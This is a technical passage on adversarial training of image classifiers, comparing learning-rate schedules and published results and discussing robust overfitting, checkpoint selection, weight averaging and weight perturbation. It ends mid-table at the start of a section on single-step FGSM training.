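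The table compares three runs of 30 epochs. The stepwise and cosine runs both start at a learning rate of 0.1, and the stepwise rate drops tenfold at epochs 20 and 25. The cyclic rate rises by 0.2/15 per epoch to a peak of 0.2 at epoch 15, then falls at the same pace, so it is 0.067 at epochs 5 and 25.

| Epoch | Stepwise | Cosine | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.067 |
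| 10 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.133 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.133 |
| 25 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.067 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The stepwise learning rate is 0.01 or less for the last ten epochs. The cosine rate is below 0.01 for about the last six, and the cyclic rate for only the last three quarters of an epoch.

The learning rate in a cyclic schedule can peak before the midpoint. *Fast is better than free* describes a peak halfway through the run, but *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) attributes to that paper a schedule that rises for 12 epochs and falls for 18. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) uses the same proportions over 200 epochs, with the peak at epoch 80.

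### Published schedules

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 adversarial training methods. Eighteen used a stepwise schedule, two used a cosine schedule and one used a cyclic schedule. Initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, and training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs. The table shows some of these schedules. The MART paper uses several learning rates, so MART's row gives the schedule from Gonçalves and colleagues' comparison.

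| Method | Initial or peak rate | Drops | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT (Mądry and colleagues) | 0.1 | 100, 150 | 200 |
| TRADES | 0.1 | 75 | 76 |
| MART (Gonçalves and colleagues) | 0.1 | 75, 90 | 100 |
| Free adversarial training | 0.1 | 100, 150 | 200 |
| MMA | 0.3 | 51, 77, 102 | 128 |
| RST | 0.1 | cosine | 100 |
| Single-step training (*Fast is better than free*) | 0.2 | cyclic | 30 |

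The original PGD-AT run trains at a reduced learning rate for half its epochs, while TRADES stops one epoch after its only learning-rate drop, before the loss of robustness that tends to follow. The published TRADES and PGD-AT networks therefore differ in schedule as well as objective.

Recent papers also vary in their schedules. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) starts with a learning rate of 0.1 and drops it at epochs 80 and 90 of 100. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) drops the rate halfway and three quarters of the way through training. *Ignition Phase* (2025) uses a cosine schedule that falls from 0.001 to zero over 100 epochs. Its initial rate is not comparable with the others because it uses Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

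### Why one rise and fall suits a short run

A high learning rate moves the weights quickly but keeps them from settling, because each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient. In a model with a single weight w and the loss w²/2, the gradient is w, and each update at learning rate η multiplies the average distance from the minimum by 1 − η. At η = 0.2, 21 updates reduce the distance to 1% of its starting value, while at η = 0.01 this takes 459. If each batch adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the gradient, the weight keeps moving around the minimum with a long-run standard deviation of √(η/(2 − η)), which is 0.33 at η = 0.2 and 0.07 at η = 0.01. If η is above 2, the weight on average moves further away with every update.

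A short run needs a high learning rate to make progress and a low one at the end to converge. The cyclic schedule provides both, and its gradual start guards against instability while the weights are still random. *Fast is better than free* sets the peak rate for each method as high as possible without making the training loss diverge.

If a 200-epoch stepwise run with its first drop at epoch 100 is stopped after 30 epochs, the learning rate is still 0.1 and the network has never trained at a low rate. However, a stepwise or cosine schedule can also be compressed into 30 epochs, as in the first table. This explains why a short run needs a complete schedule, but it doesn't show that a rise and fall is better than other shapes.

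### How much time the cyclic runs saved

*Fast is better than free* took two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for training networks quickly and cheaply: the cyclic schedule and mixed-precision arithmetic, which does much of the computation with 16-bit numbers. The researchers applied both to PGD-AT with seven attack steps, free adversarial training with eight repetitions of each batch, and single-step training from a random start. They trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it at 8/255 with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts.

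| Method | Schedule | Epochs | Minutes | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, original | stepwise | 205 | 4,966 | 87.30 | 45.80 |
| PGD-AT | cyclic | 40 | 69 | 82.46 | 50.69 |
| Free, original | stepwise | 205 | 674 | 85.96 | 46.33 |
| Free | cyclic | 96 | 21 | 78.38 | 46.18 |
| Single-step | cyclic | 30 | 12 | 83.81 | 46.06 |

The researchers timed all five methods on their own hardware, but the accuracies in the two "original" rows come from earlier papers, which used different networks and weaker 20-step attacks. The weight decay also changed, from 0.0002 to 0.0005. The rise from 45.80% to 50.69% for PGD-AT therefore does not measure the schedule's effect. The 205-epoch runs are the same ones that Pang and colleagues list as 200 epochs.

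The researchers then looked for the shortest cyclic run of each method that reached 45% robust accuracy.

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 |
| Free | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| Single-step | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |

In free training, each repetition of a batch counts towards the epoch total, so its 80 epochs are only ten passes through the images. The times per epoch closely follow the number of pairs of forward and backward passes per batch, which is eight for PGD-AT, two for single-step training and one for free training. Over the whole run, PGD-AT and free training take the same time because each needs 80 pairs for every batch of images, while single-step training needs 30.

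The shortest PGD-AT run took 1/284 of the original time, but the schedule can account for only part of this saving. The number of epochs fell by a factor of 20.5 and the time per epoch by a factor of 13.9. The epochs were probably faster because of a smaller network and mixed precision. In the paper's ImageNet comparison, mixed precision alone cut the total time by 17% for single-step training and 26% for free training.

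In these experiments, longer runs with the same schedule shape also reached higher robust accuracy. Ten epochs of cyclic PGD-AT were enough for 45% robust accuracy, and 40 epochs gave 50.69% with the same network, attack and peak learning rate. On ImageNet at 4/255, doubling a cyclic free run from 15 to 30 epochs raised robust accuracy from 22.18% to 27.08%. The original free run, with 92 epochs and some other differences, reached 31.08%. A very short run can therefore lower robust accuracy by several points, even with a complete schedule.

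### Adding only the rise

One difference between cyclic and stepwise schedules is that cyclic ones begin with warm-up, a gradual rise in the learning rate. Pang and colleagues tested warm-up separately by adding it to stepwise PGD-AT. Their standard run lasted 110 epochs, with an initial rate of 0.1 and tenfold drops at epochs 100 and 105, and they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10. In the other runs, the rate rose linearly from zero to 0.1 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent.

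| Warm-up | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52 | 48.51 | 86.07 | 52.19 |
| 10 epochs | 82.45 | 48.26 | 86.35 | 51.96 |
| 15 epochs | 82.64 | 48.12 | 86.63 | 52.13 |
| 20 epochs | 82.31 | 48.37 | 86.41 | 51.75 |

Robust accuracy was slightly lower with warm-up in all six cases, by at most 0.44 points. When Pang and colleagues trained TRADES with five random seeds, its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.24 points, so differences this small could be due to chance. Their conclusion that warm-up is unnecessary applies to a long run at a moderate learning rate, but a 15-epoch run whose learning rate climbs to 0.2 might still need it.

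They also moved the drops from epochs 100 and 105 to 40 and 45 in runs with a lower weight decay, which overfit sooner. These networks matched the clean accuracy of the standard run but were still less robust. An earlier drop therefore doesn't make up for low weight decay, but this test can't isolate the effect of the drop because both settings changed together.

### Different shapes at the same length

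Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Robustness and Generalization of Deep Neural Network*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with both a stepwise and a cyclic schedule. The stepwise rate dropped tenfold after two thirds of the run and again after five sixths. Each cell below gives the stepwise result first and the cyclic result second, in percent.

| Method | Epochs | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
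|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 | 200 | 86.67 / 86.23 | 46.75 / 47.40 | 41.9 / 42.9 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 200 | 81.88 / 82.03 | 54.15 / 52.80 | 47.1 / 48.0 |
| PGD-AT | 50 | 82.29 / 82.93 | 50.50 / 50.20 | 47.0 / 47.0 |
| Free | 50 | 83.30 / 83.36 | 49.65 / 50.55 | 43.0 / 45.5 |

The cyclic schedule did not make training faster. PGD-AT took 179 minutes with either schedule, and TRADES with β = 6 took 627. A cyclic schedule saves time only if it allows training for fewer epochs.

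For TRADES, the cyclic schedule was about one point better under AutoAttack at both values of β, although at β = 6 it was 1.35 points worse under PGD-20. Yang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 test images, so one point is ten images, and the table doesn't include the variation between training runs. They also trained TRADES with an additional loss term of their own at 16 different settings. Across these and the two plain versions, the cyclic schedule scored higher under AutoAttack in 14 of 18 cases, lower in three and the same in one, with an average lead of 0.6 points. All these results come from the same images, but the pattern makes chance a less likely explanation.

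Even if the cyclic schedule's lead is real, the shape of the schedule might not be the cause. With TRADES, the cyclic runs peaked at a learning rate of 0.2, while the stepwise runs started at 0.1. With PGD-AT, both schedules reached 0.2 and there was no difference under AutoAttack. Results from free training suggest that shape does matter, because both schedules reached 0.1 and the cyclic one was still 2.5 points better. The stepwise runs in this part of the paper also began with a warm-up over the first tenth of the epochs, so the comparison is mainly between two ways of lowering the rate.

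The stepwise PGD-AT result also shows that a stepwise schedule can work in only 50 epochs. Yang and colleagues did not compare the schedules at 10 or 15 epochs, where the savings in *Fast is better than free* were largest.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with several schedules and compared the best robust accuracy that each run reached at any point. None of the smoother schedules matched the stepwise one, whose robust accuracy jumped just after the first drop in the learning rate. This favours a stepwise schedule when the researcher can save the network at that moment. It is weaker evidence about the network at the end of the run, because robust accuracy later fell with every schedule. Pang and colleagues add that Rice and colleagues used Adam for the cyclic schedule. In Pang and colleagues' own stepwise tests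 on ResNet-18, Adam lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 44.04%, so the optimizer may explain some of the cyclic schedule's deficit.

The best schedule may also depend on the amount of data. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) compared TRADES training under a stepwise schedule, a cosine schedule and one that halves the rate every epoch after epoch 75. Halving takes the rate from 0.1 to below 0.001 in seven epochs, so the network trains only briefly at low rates, where it might overfit. This schedule worked best when the training data was CIFAR-10 alone. With 500,000 additional unlabelled images, overfitting was much less severe and the cosine schedule worked best.

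*A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020) compared six learning-rate schedules for adversarial training that starts from an already trained network. Long periods at a constant rate and more epochs both made overfitting worse. In training without attacks, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* found that a 300-epoch cyclic schedule reduced the gap between training and test accuracy but gave slightly lower test accuracy than a stepwise schedule.

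No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare schedules for adversarial training under AutoAttack. Each paper from these years tends to use one schedule for every method, which makes the methods easier to compare but doesn't show how the schedule affects robustness.

### Where shape and length change together

Pang and colleagues' results for WideResNet-34-10 include two short cyclic runs with the same weight decay as their standard PGD-AT run.

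| Method | Schedule | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | stepwise | 110 | 86.07 | 52.19 |
| Free, four repetitions | cyclic | 24 | 88.17 | 45.66 |
| Single-step | cyclic | 15 | 82.93 | 44.06 |

PGD-AT is 6.5 points more robust than free training and 8.1 points more robust than single-step training. The attack, the schedule's shape and the number of epochs all differ, so the table can't show how much each contributes.

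Li and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 with a fixed single-step attack from a random start for up to 100 epochs, lowering the learning rate in steps at epochs 50 and 75, using 25 random seeds. Every run suffered catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks, before epoch 70. Runs that collapsed before the first drop in learning rate had lower peak robustness than a 30-epoch run with a cyclic schedule, while those that collapsed after it had higher peak robustness. Reaching a low learning rate clearly helped, but the runs that lasted past the drop had also trained for at least 20 more epochs than the cyclic run.

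Li and colleagues concluded that single-step training works only with a cyclic schedule and few epochs. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the number of epochs matters more than this implies. Their 40-epoch stepwise run did not collapse and reached 40.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 40.2% for a 50-epoch cyclic run. They had shortened the stepwise run because of overfitting, so the cyclic schedule may have delayed the collapse somewhat. But Li and colleagues also saw a 30-epoch cyclic run collapse at around epoch 26, so a ten-epoch difference between single runs could be due to the random seed.

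## Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Adversarial training can make a network less robust if it runs too long. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually levels off, so researchers can keep the network from the last epoch. Rice and colleagues showed the difference when they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 with PGD-AT, cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150 of 200, and tracked robust test error (100% minus robust accuracy) under ten-step PGD at 8/255. The error was lowest shortly after the first cut, at 43.2%, and rose to 51.4% by the end of the run, so most of the second half of training had made the network less robust.

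Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising all the while, which is why Rice and colleagues called the effect robust overfitting. The gap can become very large. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, a PreActResNet-18 finished 200 epochs of PGD-AT with 84% robust accuracy on its training images and 43% on test images, whereas ordinary training leaves a gap of under ten points in clean accuracy. Watching the training images therefore gives no warning. (Catastrophic overfitting is a separate failure, which a stronger attack does reveal on the training images.)

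### Datasets and norms

Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on all four datasets they tried and under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. One dataset, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers. The table shows their errors converted to accuracies in percent. "Best" is the epoch with the highest robust test accuracy, and "final" is the average of the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
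|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 37.0 | 5.2 | 59.9 | 36.8 |

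On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rises slightly while robust accuracy falls by 8.2 points, so choosing a checkpoint by clean accuracy would favour the overfitted network. The ImageNet figures are less reliable than the others. They come from published networks that Rice and colleagues trained further at a low learning rate, and the final robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ run had a standard deviation of almost nine points. The paper also gives conflicting perturbation budgets for the ℓ2 run.

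The decline can begin before the learning rate first drops. This happened on SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and in the ℓ2 run the decline began as early as the tenth epoch. A fixed rule such as "stop just after the first drop" would fail on SVHN.

### The effect of the schedule

The decline on CIFAR-10 closely followed a learning-rate drop, so Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules on PreActResNet-18. One lowered the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs for 500 epochs, and another lowered it linearly from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150. The third was a cosine schedule, and the fourth was a cyclic schedule that peaked at 0.2 at epoch 80 of 200. None matched the stepwise schedule's peak robustness, because they improved more gradually and overfitting began before they reached it.

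The cyclic run reached its best checkpoint near the end, when the learning rate was already low. Stretching it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final network less robust. A short cyclic run can avoid the decline. Single-step training with a 50-epoch cyclic schedule ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, slightly above the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch stepwise run (46.3%). But the network was undertrained with too few epochs and overfit again with too many.

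For the stepwise schedule, the size of the first learning rate drop mattered more than its timing. Dropping the rate to 0.01 at epoch 100 gave a best robust accuracy of 53.3%. Moving the drop to epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 lowered this by at most 0.7 points. Dropping the rate only to 0.05 lowered it to 50.7%, while dropping it to 0.006 raised it to 54.0%.

### TRADES stops one epoch after its first drop

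The TRADES paper describes 100 epochs of training with learning-rate drops at epochs 75 and 90, but the published code stops at epoch 76. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after the first drop was the most robust, so the code's stopping point amounts to early stopping. With Mądry and colleagues' 200-epoch schedule, TRADES peaked at 55.9% robust accuracy and ended at 49.4%.

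They then applied early stopping to PGD-AT as well. Under the TRADES paper's own 20-step attack, the best PGD-AT checkpoint had 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Under Rice and colleagues' slightly stronger version of PGD, the figures were 56.8% for PGD-AT and 55.0% for TRADES. Much of the apparent benefit of the TRADES objective had come from early stopping.

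AutoAttack results support this. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports 52.60% for its best PGD-AT checkpoint on WideResNet-34-10. The original TRADES network beats that checkpoint by only half a point, compared with nine points over the earlier PGD-AT model. The newer PGD-AT run also used ten attack steps instead of seven and a higher weight decay, so stopping time may not explain all of the improvement.

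Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a more controlled comparison in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*. They trained ResNet-18 for 120 epochs with each objective and ran AutoAttack on both the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 accuracy and the final one.

| Objective | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, final | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
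| PGD-AT | 46.33 | 41.36 | 23.85 | 19.55 |
| TRADES | 48.04 | 46.80 | 23.91 | 22.70 |
| MART | 47.45 | 43.65 | 24.13 | 22.35 |

On CIFAR-10, TRADES leads PGD-AT by 5.4 points at the end of training but by only 1.7 at the best checkpoints. On CIFAR-100, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to almost nothing. TRADES has the advantage of overfitting less, but saving the right PGD-AT checkpoint provides most of the same benefit.

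### Ordinary remedies for overfitting

Rice and colleagues also tested standard remedies for overfitting on PreActResNet-18. Models trained with Cutout, which masks a square patch of each training image, finished training at 51.2% robust accuracy. Those trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, finished at 50.9%. Early stopping alone gave 53.1%, and adding either technique to it brought no significant gain.

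Half a million additional unlabelled images did help, raising the best checkpoint's robust accuracy to 59.8%. However, robust accuracy then varied by almost ten points across epochs, even after training had converged, and the final epochs averaged 52.9%. The choice of checkpoint can therefore matter as much when a network isn't overfitting as when it is.

### Weight averaging

Late in training, each batch still pushes the weights in a slightly different direction. Weight averaging smooths out this movement by keeping a second copy of the network, whose weights are the average of those the first copy has passed through. In the simplest version, after n saved sets of weights, the average θ̄ takes in the current weights θ by

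θ̄ ← (n·θ̄ + θ)/(n + 1).

Training continues from θ, and only the test uses θ̄. The method costs almost no computation, since it needs no additional gradients.

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) tested weight averaging on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs. Weight averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.2% to 40.0% at the end of training, and from 45.4% to 47.0% with early stopping. The 47.0% was the best result in the paper's main table among methods that used only CIFAR-10 images. The test covered 1,000 images, so the 1.6-point gain with early stopping means 16 more images classified correctly, and the lead over TRADES, the runner-up, is only four images.

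Weight averaging is a poor substitute for early stopping, which improved the averaged network by another seven points. When all the recent weights are overfitted, their average is overfitted too, and the averaged network still ended with 90% robust accuracy on its training images, about the same as without averaging.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the images. Write ρ(θ) for the average worst-case loss that PGD-AT minimizes. AWP minimizes instead

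min_θ max_v ρ(θ + v), with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖ for every layer l,

where v is a change to the weights and γ limits its size relative to each layer. The limit has to be relative because a network with ReLU units computes the same function if one layer's weights grow tenfold and the next layer's shrink tenfold. Each image has its own perturbation δ, but all the images in a batch share the same v.

After generating PGD examples as usual, the algorithm updates the weights in two steps:

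1. It computes the gradient g of the batch loss with respect to the weights and moves uphill to θ + v, where v_l = γ‖θ_l‖ · g_l/‖g_l‖.
2. It computes a new gradient at θ + v and applies it to the original weights: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + v).

With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have a norm of 20 moves by a distance of 0.1 in the first step. This step needs one additional pair of forward and backward passes. Ten-step PGD-AT already needs eleven, so the additional cost should be about 9%, close to the 8% that *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports. The paper gives these CIFAR-10 accuracies for WideResNet-34-10, taking the best checkpoint for each attack:

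| Objective | Clean | Clean with AWP | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 86.07 | 85.57 | 52.60 | 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 85.36 | 53.08 | 56.17 |
| MART | 84.17 | 84.43 | 51.10 | 54.23 |

The 3.1-point gain for TRADES may be overstated. Its AutoAttack accuracy without AWP is identical to RobustBench's figure for the network Zhang and colleagues released, but that network's clean accuracy is 84.92%, not 84.65%. The row therefore seems to combine results from two networks, and some of the gain could come from training differences other than AWP.

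AWP improves robustness far more at the last checkpoint than at the best one. On PreActResNet-18, plain PGD-AT fell from 52.79% accuracy under PGD-20 at its best checkpoint to 44.44% at its last, while PGD-AT with AWP fell only from 55.39% to 54.73%. The gain from AWP is therefore 2.6 points at the best checkpoint and 10.3 at the last. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise attributes most of AWP's benefit to suppressing overfitting, and found that large weight perturbations made even the best checkpoint less robust. Its explanation is that resisting changes to the weights takes up capacity the network could have used to resist changes to the image.

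The direction of the weight perturbation also matters. Random perturbations barely affected test robustness up to γ = 0.3 and reduced it at γ = 0.6 and above.

### Parameter interpolation

Liu and colleagues average the weights of successive epochs and, unlike weight averaging, continue training from the result. If θ_t is the set of weights at the end of epoch t, the next epoch starts from

θ′_t = λ·θ′_(t−1) + (1 − λ)·θ_t, where λ = (t + 1)/(t + 10).

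The coefficient λ is 0.18 after the first epoch, so the network keeps 82% of that epoch's movement. After epoch 120, λ is 0.93 and the network keeps 7%. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on WideResNet-32-10, with the three original losses unchanged.

| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, interpolated | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 47.78 | 48.35 | 23.99 | 29.47 |
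| TRADES | 50.38 | 53.73 | 26.76 | 29.25 |
| MART | 49.58 | 52.84 | 26.46 | 28.79 |

The gains range from 0.6 to 5.5 points. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they measured these at the best or final checkpoint, so it's hard to tell how much interpolation adds on top of early stopping. On CIFAR-10, interpolated PGD-AT scores well below the 52.60% that the AWP paper reports for plain PGD-AT at its best checkpoint, although that network was slightly deeper and its training settings differed.

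Their theoretical argument shows only that when λ is close to 1, the network's predictions change little from one epoch to the next. That would slow any late change, harmful or not, so part of the benefit may come from the network changing less during the epochs in which it would otherwise overfit.

### Flat minima as an explanation

Training and test images produce slightly different losses for the same weights, so the weights that minimize the training loss usually don't quite minimize the test loss. If the test loss rises by ½kr² at a distance r from its minimum, where k is the curvature, then a distance of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss when k is 1 and 0.5 when k is 100. A flat minimum should therefore generalize better than a sharp one. AWP applies this idea by training the network to have a low loss at nearby weights too.

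Stutz and colleagues measured flatness by how much the loss on PGD examples rises when the weights change:

E_ν[ max_δ L(θ + ν, x + δ, y) ] − max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y).

Here ν is a random change to the weights of up to half of each layer's norm. A worst-case version searches for the most harmful ν within 0.075% of the norm. Both measures use fresh adversarial examples generated for the changed weights. Earlier studies that found no link between flatness and robustness had reused examples from the unchanged network, which underestimates the loss.

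The table gives their AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10, with the two flatness measures for networks trained without early stopping. Lower values mean flatter minima.

| Training | Final accuracy | With early stopping | Random changes | Worst-case changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, stepwise | 37.2 | 45.4 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| MART | 39.0 | 45.3 | 0.73 | 3.17 |
| Weight averaging | 40.0 | 47.0 | 1.28 | 5.98 |
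| TRADES | 43.3 | 46.6 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| AWP | 45.7 | 46.4 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| PGD-AT, cyclic | 46.4 | 46.4 | 0.35 | 1.50 |

Accuracies at the final checkpoint differ by up to 9.2 points, but with early stopping they differ by at most 1.7. Training to the end did not lower the cyclic run's accuracy, while it lowered MART's by 6.3 points.

Across all the networks tested, flatness under random weight changes had a correlation of 0.85 with robust loss on test images. Within a single PGD-AT run, the minimum became sharper just as the test loss began to rise. Flatness measured on training images also predicted test robustness, so the link doesn't depend on using the same images for both measurements. AWP deliberately flattens the loss and nearly eliminates overfitting, which is evidence that the link is causal.

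Flatness does not predict several other results, though. Weight averaging made the final network 2.8 points more robust without making its minimum flatter under random changes to the weights. Label smoothing cut the measure based on these random changes from 1.21 to 0.65 but raised final accuracy by only 1.6 points. Such methods can lower a very high loss by making wrong predictions less confident without correcting them. The worst-case measure, which is closest to what AWP optimizes, had a correlation of only 0.54 with robust loss. By that measure, AWP's minimum was sharper than that of TRADES.

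A flat minimum also doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* compared five methods, and early-stopped PGD-AT had the flattest loss but not the highest robust accuracy, because its robust accuracy on the training images had reached only about 60%. Flatness predicts the gap between training and test robustness better than it predicts test robustness.

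### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied which features a network stops using as it overfits. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel is good evidence against the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. But a wheel also raises the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, and the usual training label gives "truck" a target probability of zero. Wei et al. hypothesize that a network learns shared features while its loss is high, then discards them to reduce the remaining loss, even though they would help on new images.

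To test this, they broke down each class score into the contributions of the features in the network's last layer. They averaged these contributions over the adversarial examples of each class and computed the cosine similarity between every two classes. The sum of the positive similarities, which they call class attribution similarity (CAS), is at most 90 for ten classes. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at three budgets, with these results:

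| Training budget | CAS, epoch 10 / best / last | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 / best / last |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 / 25.6 / 9.0 | 36.9 / 47.8 / 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 / 18.9 / 8.7 | 29.8 / 38.7 / 34.1 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 / 17.5 / 8.4 | 23.8 / 31.3 / 28.1 |

CAS rises until the best checkpoint and then falls steeply. Both CAS and robust accuracy fall less at the larger budgets, where the network learns fewer shared features to begin with. At 2/255, where overfitting is mild, CAS hardly changes. Wei and colleagues found the same decline on CIFAR-100, on Tiny ImageNet, under the ℓ2 norm and in a small vision transformer. The decline largely disappeared when they trained with softer labels from a teacher network, which can assign some probability to "truck" for a picture of a car.

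A simplified model shows how training can discard useful features. Each of three classes has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier gives weight w₁ to a class's own feature and w₂ to the shared ones. The correct class's worst-case margin over any one rival then has mean (w₁ + w₂)(μ − 2ε) and standard deviation σ√(w₁² + w₂²). If μ − 2ε is half of σ, the correct class outscores that rival 69% of the time with w₂ = 0 and 76% of the time with w₂ = w₁, because combining two noisy features reduces the relative noise. But the training loss in this model depends only on the higher-scoring rival, and minimizing it sets w₂ to zero whenever ε is above ½(μ − σ/√π), as it is in this example.

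The model describes where training ends up, so it doesn't predict that a network will first learn shared features and later lose them, or that it will start losing them after a learning-rate drop. CAS is also an incomplete guide to robustness. At 8/255, the last epoch has a much lower CAS than epoch 10, but its robust accuracy is 5.6 points higher. The hypothesis doesn't by itself explain why perturbing or averaging the weights should help. It may be compatible with the flatness explanation, since it concerns the features a network uses and flatness concerns the shape of the network's loss. However, the evidence for shared features is mostly correlational so far.

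### Choosing a checkpoint without test data

Many published "best" figures come from the checkpoint that did best on the test images, which makes them slightly optimistic. Rice and colleagues showed that this is unnecessary. They held back 1,000 of CIFAR-10's training images, chose the PreActResNet-18 checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on those, and obtained 53.1% on the test images. The best checkpoint chosen with the test images themselves had 53.3%. A practical procedure based on their result is:

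1. Set aside 1,000 training images before training starts, and never train on them.
2. After every epoch, attack these images with ten-step PGD from a random start, at the budget that the final test will use. Save the network whenever its robust accuracy reaches a new high.
3. Continue past the first learning-rate drop, and stop once robust accuracy has stayed clearly below its peak for several epochs.
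4. Run AutoAttack on the test images once, using the saved network.

With 1,000 validation images and a robust accuracy near 53%, the standard error is about 1.6 points. This is precise enough to avoid a checkpoint whose robust accuracy has fallen by eight points, but not to rank neighbouring checkpoints that are nearly equal. With a cyclic schedule, the same images can be used to choose between runs of different lengths. With weight averaging, validation should use the averaged copy of the network.

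Objectives should be compared using the same procedure for each one, or the comparison will again confuse the effect of the objective with that of the stopping time. With TRADES, gradient masking could make step 2 save a network that only looks robust, so the held-out images should also be attacked with Square Attack, which does not use gradients, before a checkpoint is accepted.

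## Random starts and training with a single attack step

In multi-step training, the random start probably matters little, because later steps can make up for a bad starting point. PGD-AT can even start at the clean image, and the pseudocode in *Fast is better than free* treats the random start as optional. (TRADES, by contrast, needs its Gaussian start.)

A random start also gives the network more varied training examples, but PGD-AT doesn't seem to need this variety. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255. One version moved each finished perturbation to a corner of the ball, so every pixel value changed by exactly 8/255 up or down. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD. This evidence is indirect because the experiment restricted where the attack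 ended rather than where it began.

When the attack has only one step, no later step can correct the first, so the starting point can determine whether the network becomes robust at all.

### FGSM with a random start

*Fast is better than free* made single-step training work at 8/255 with a method known as FGSM-RS. For each pixel value, it draws a random number η evenly from −ε to ε, and then computes the perturbation

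δ = Π( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) ), with α = 1.25ε.

At ε = 8/255, the attack step is ten brightness levels. Suppose the loss rises as a certain pixel value rises. If the random start lowered that value by 5, the step brings it to 5 above its original value, or +5. If the start raised it by 3, the step takes it to +13 and the projection returns it to +8. Any start of −2 or higher ends at +8, so 62.5% of pixel values change by the full budget, and the rest end between +2 and +8.

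The researchers compared several starts and step sizes with the same network, 30-epoch cyclic schedule and PGD test as in their CIFAR-10 timing experiments. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Start | Step size | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
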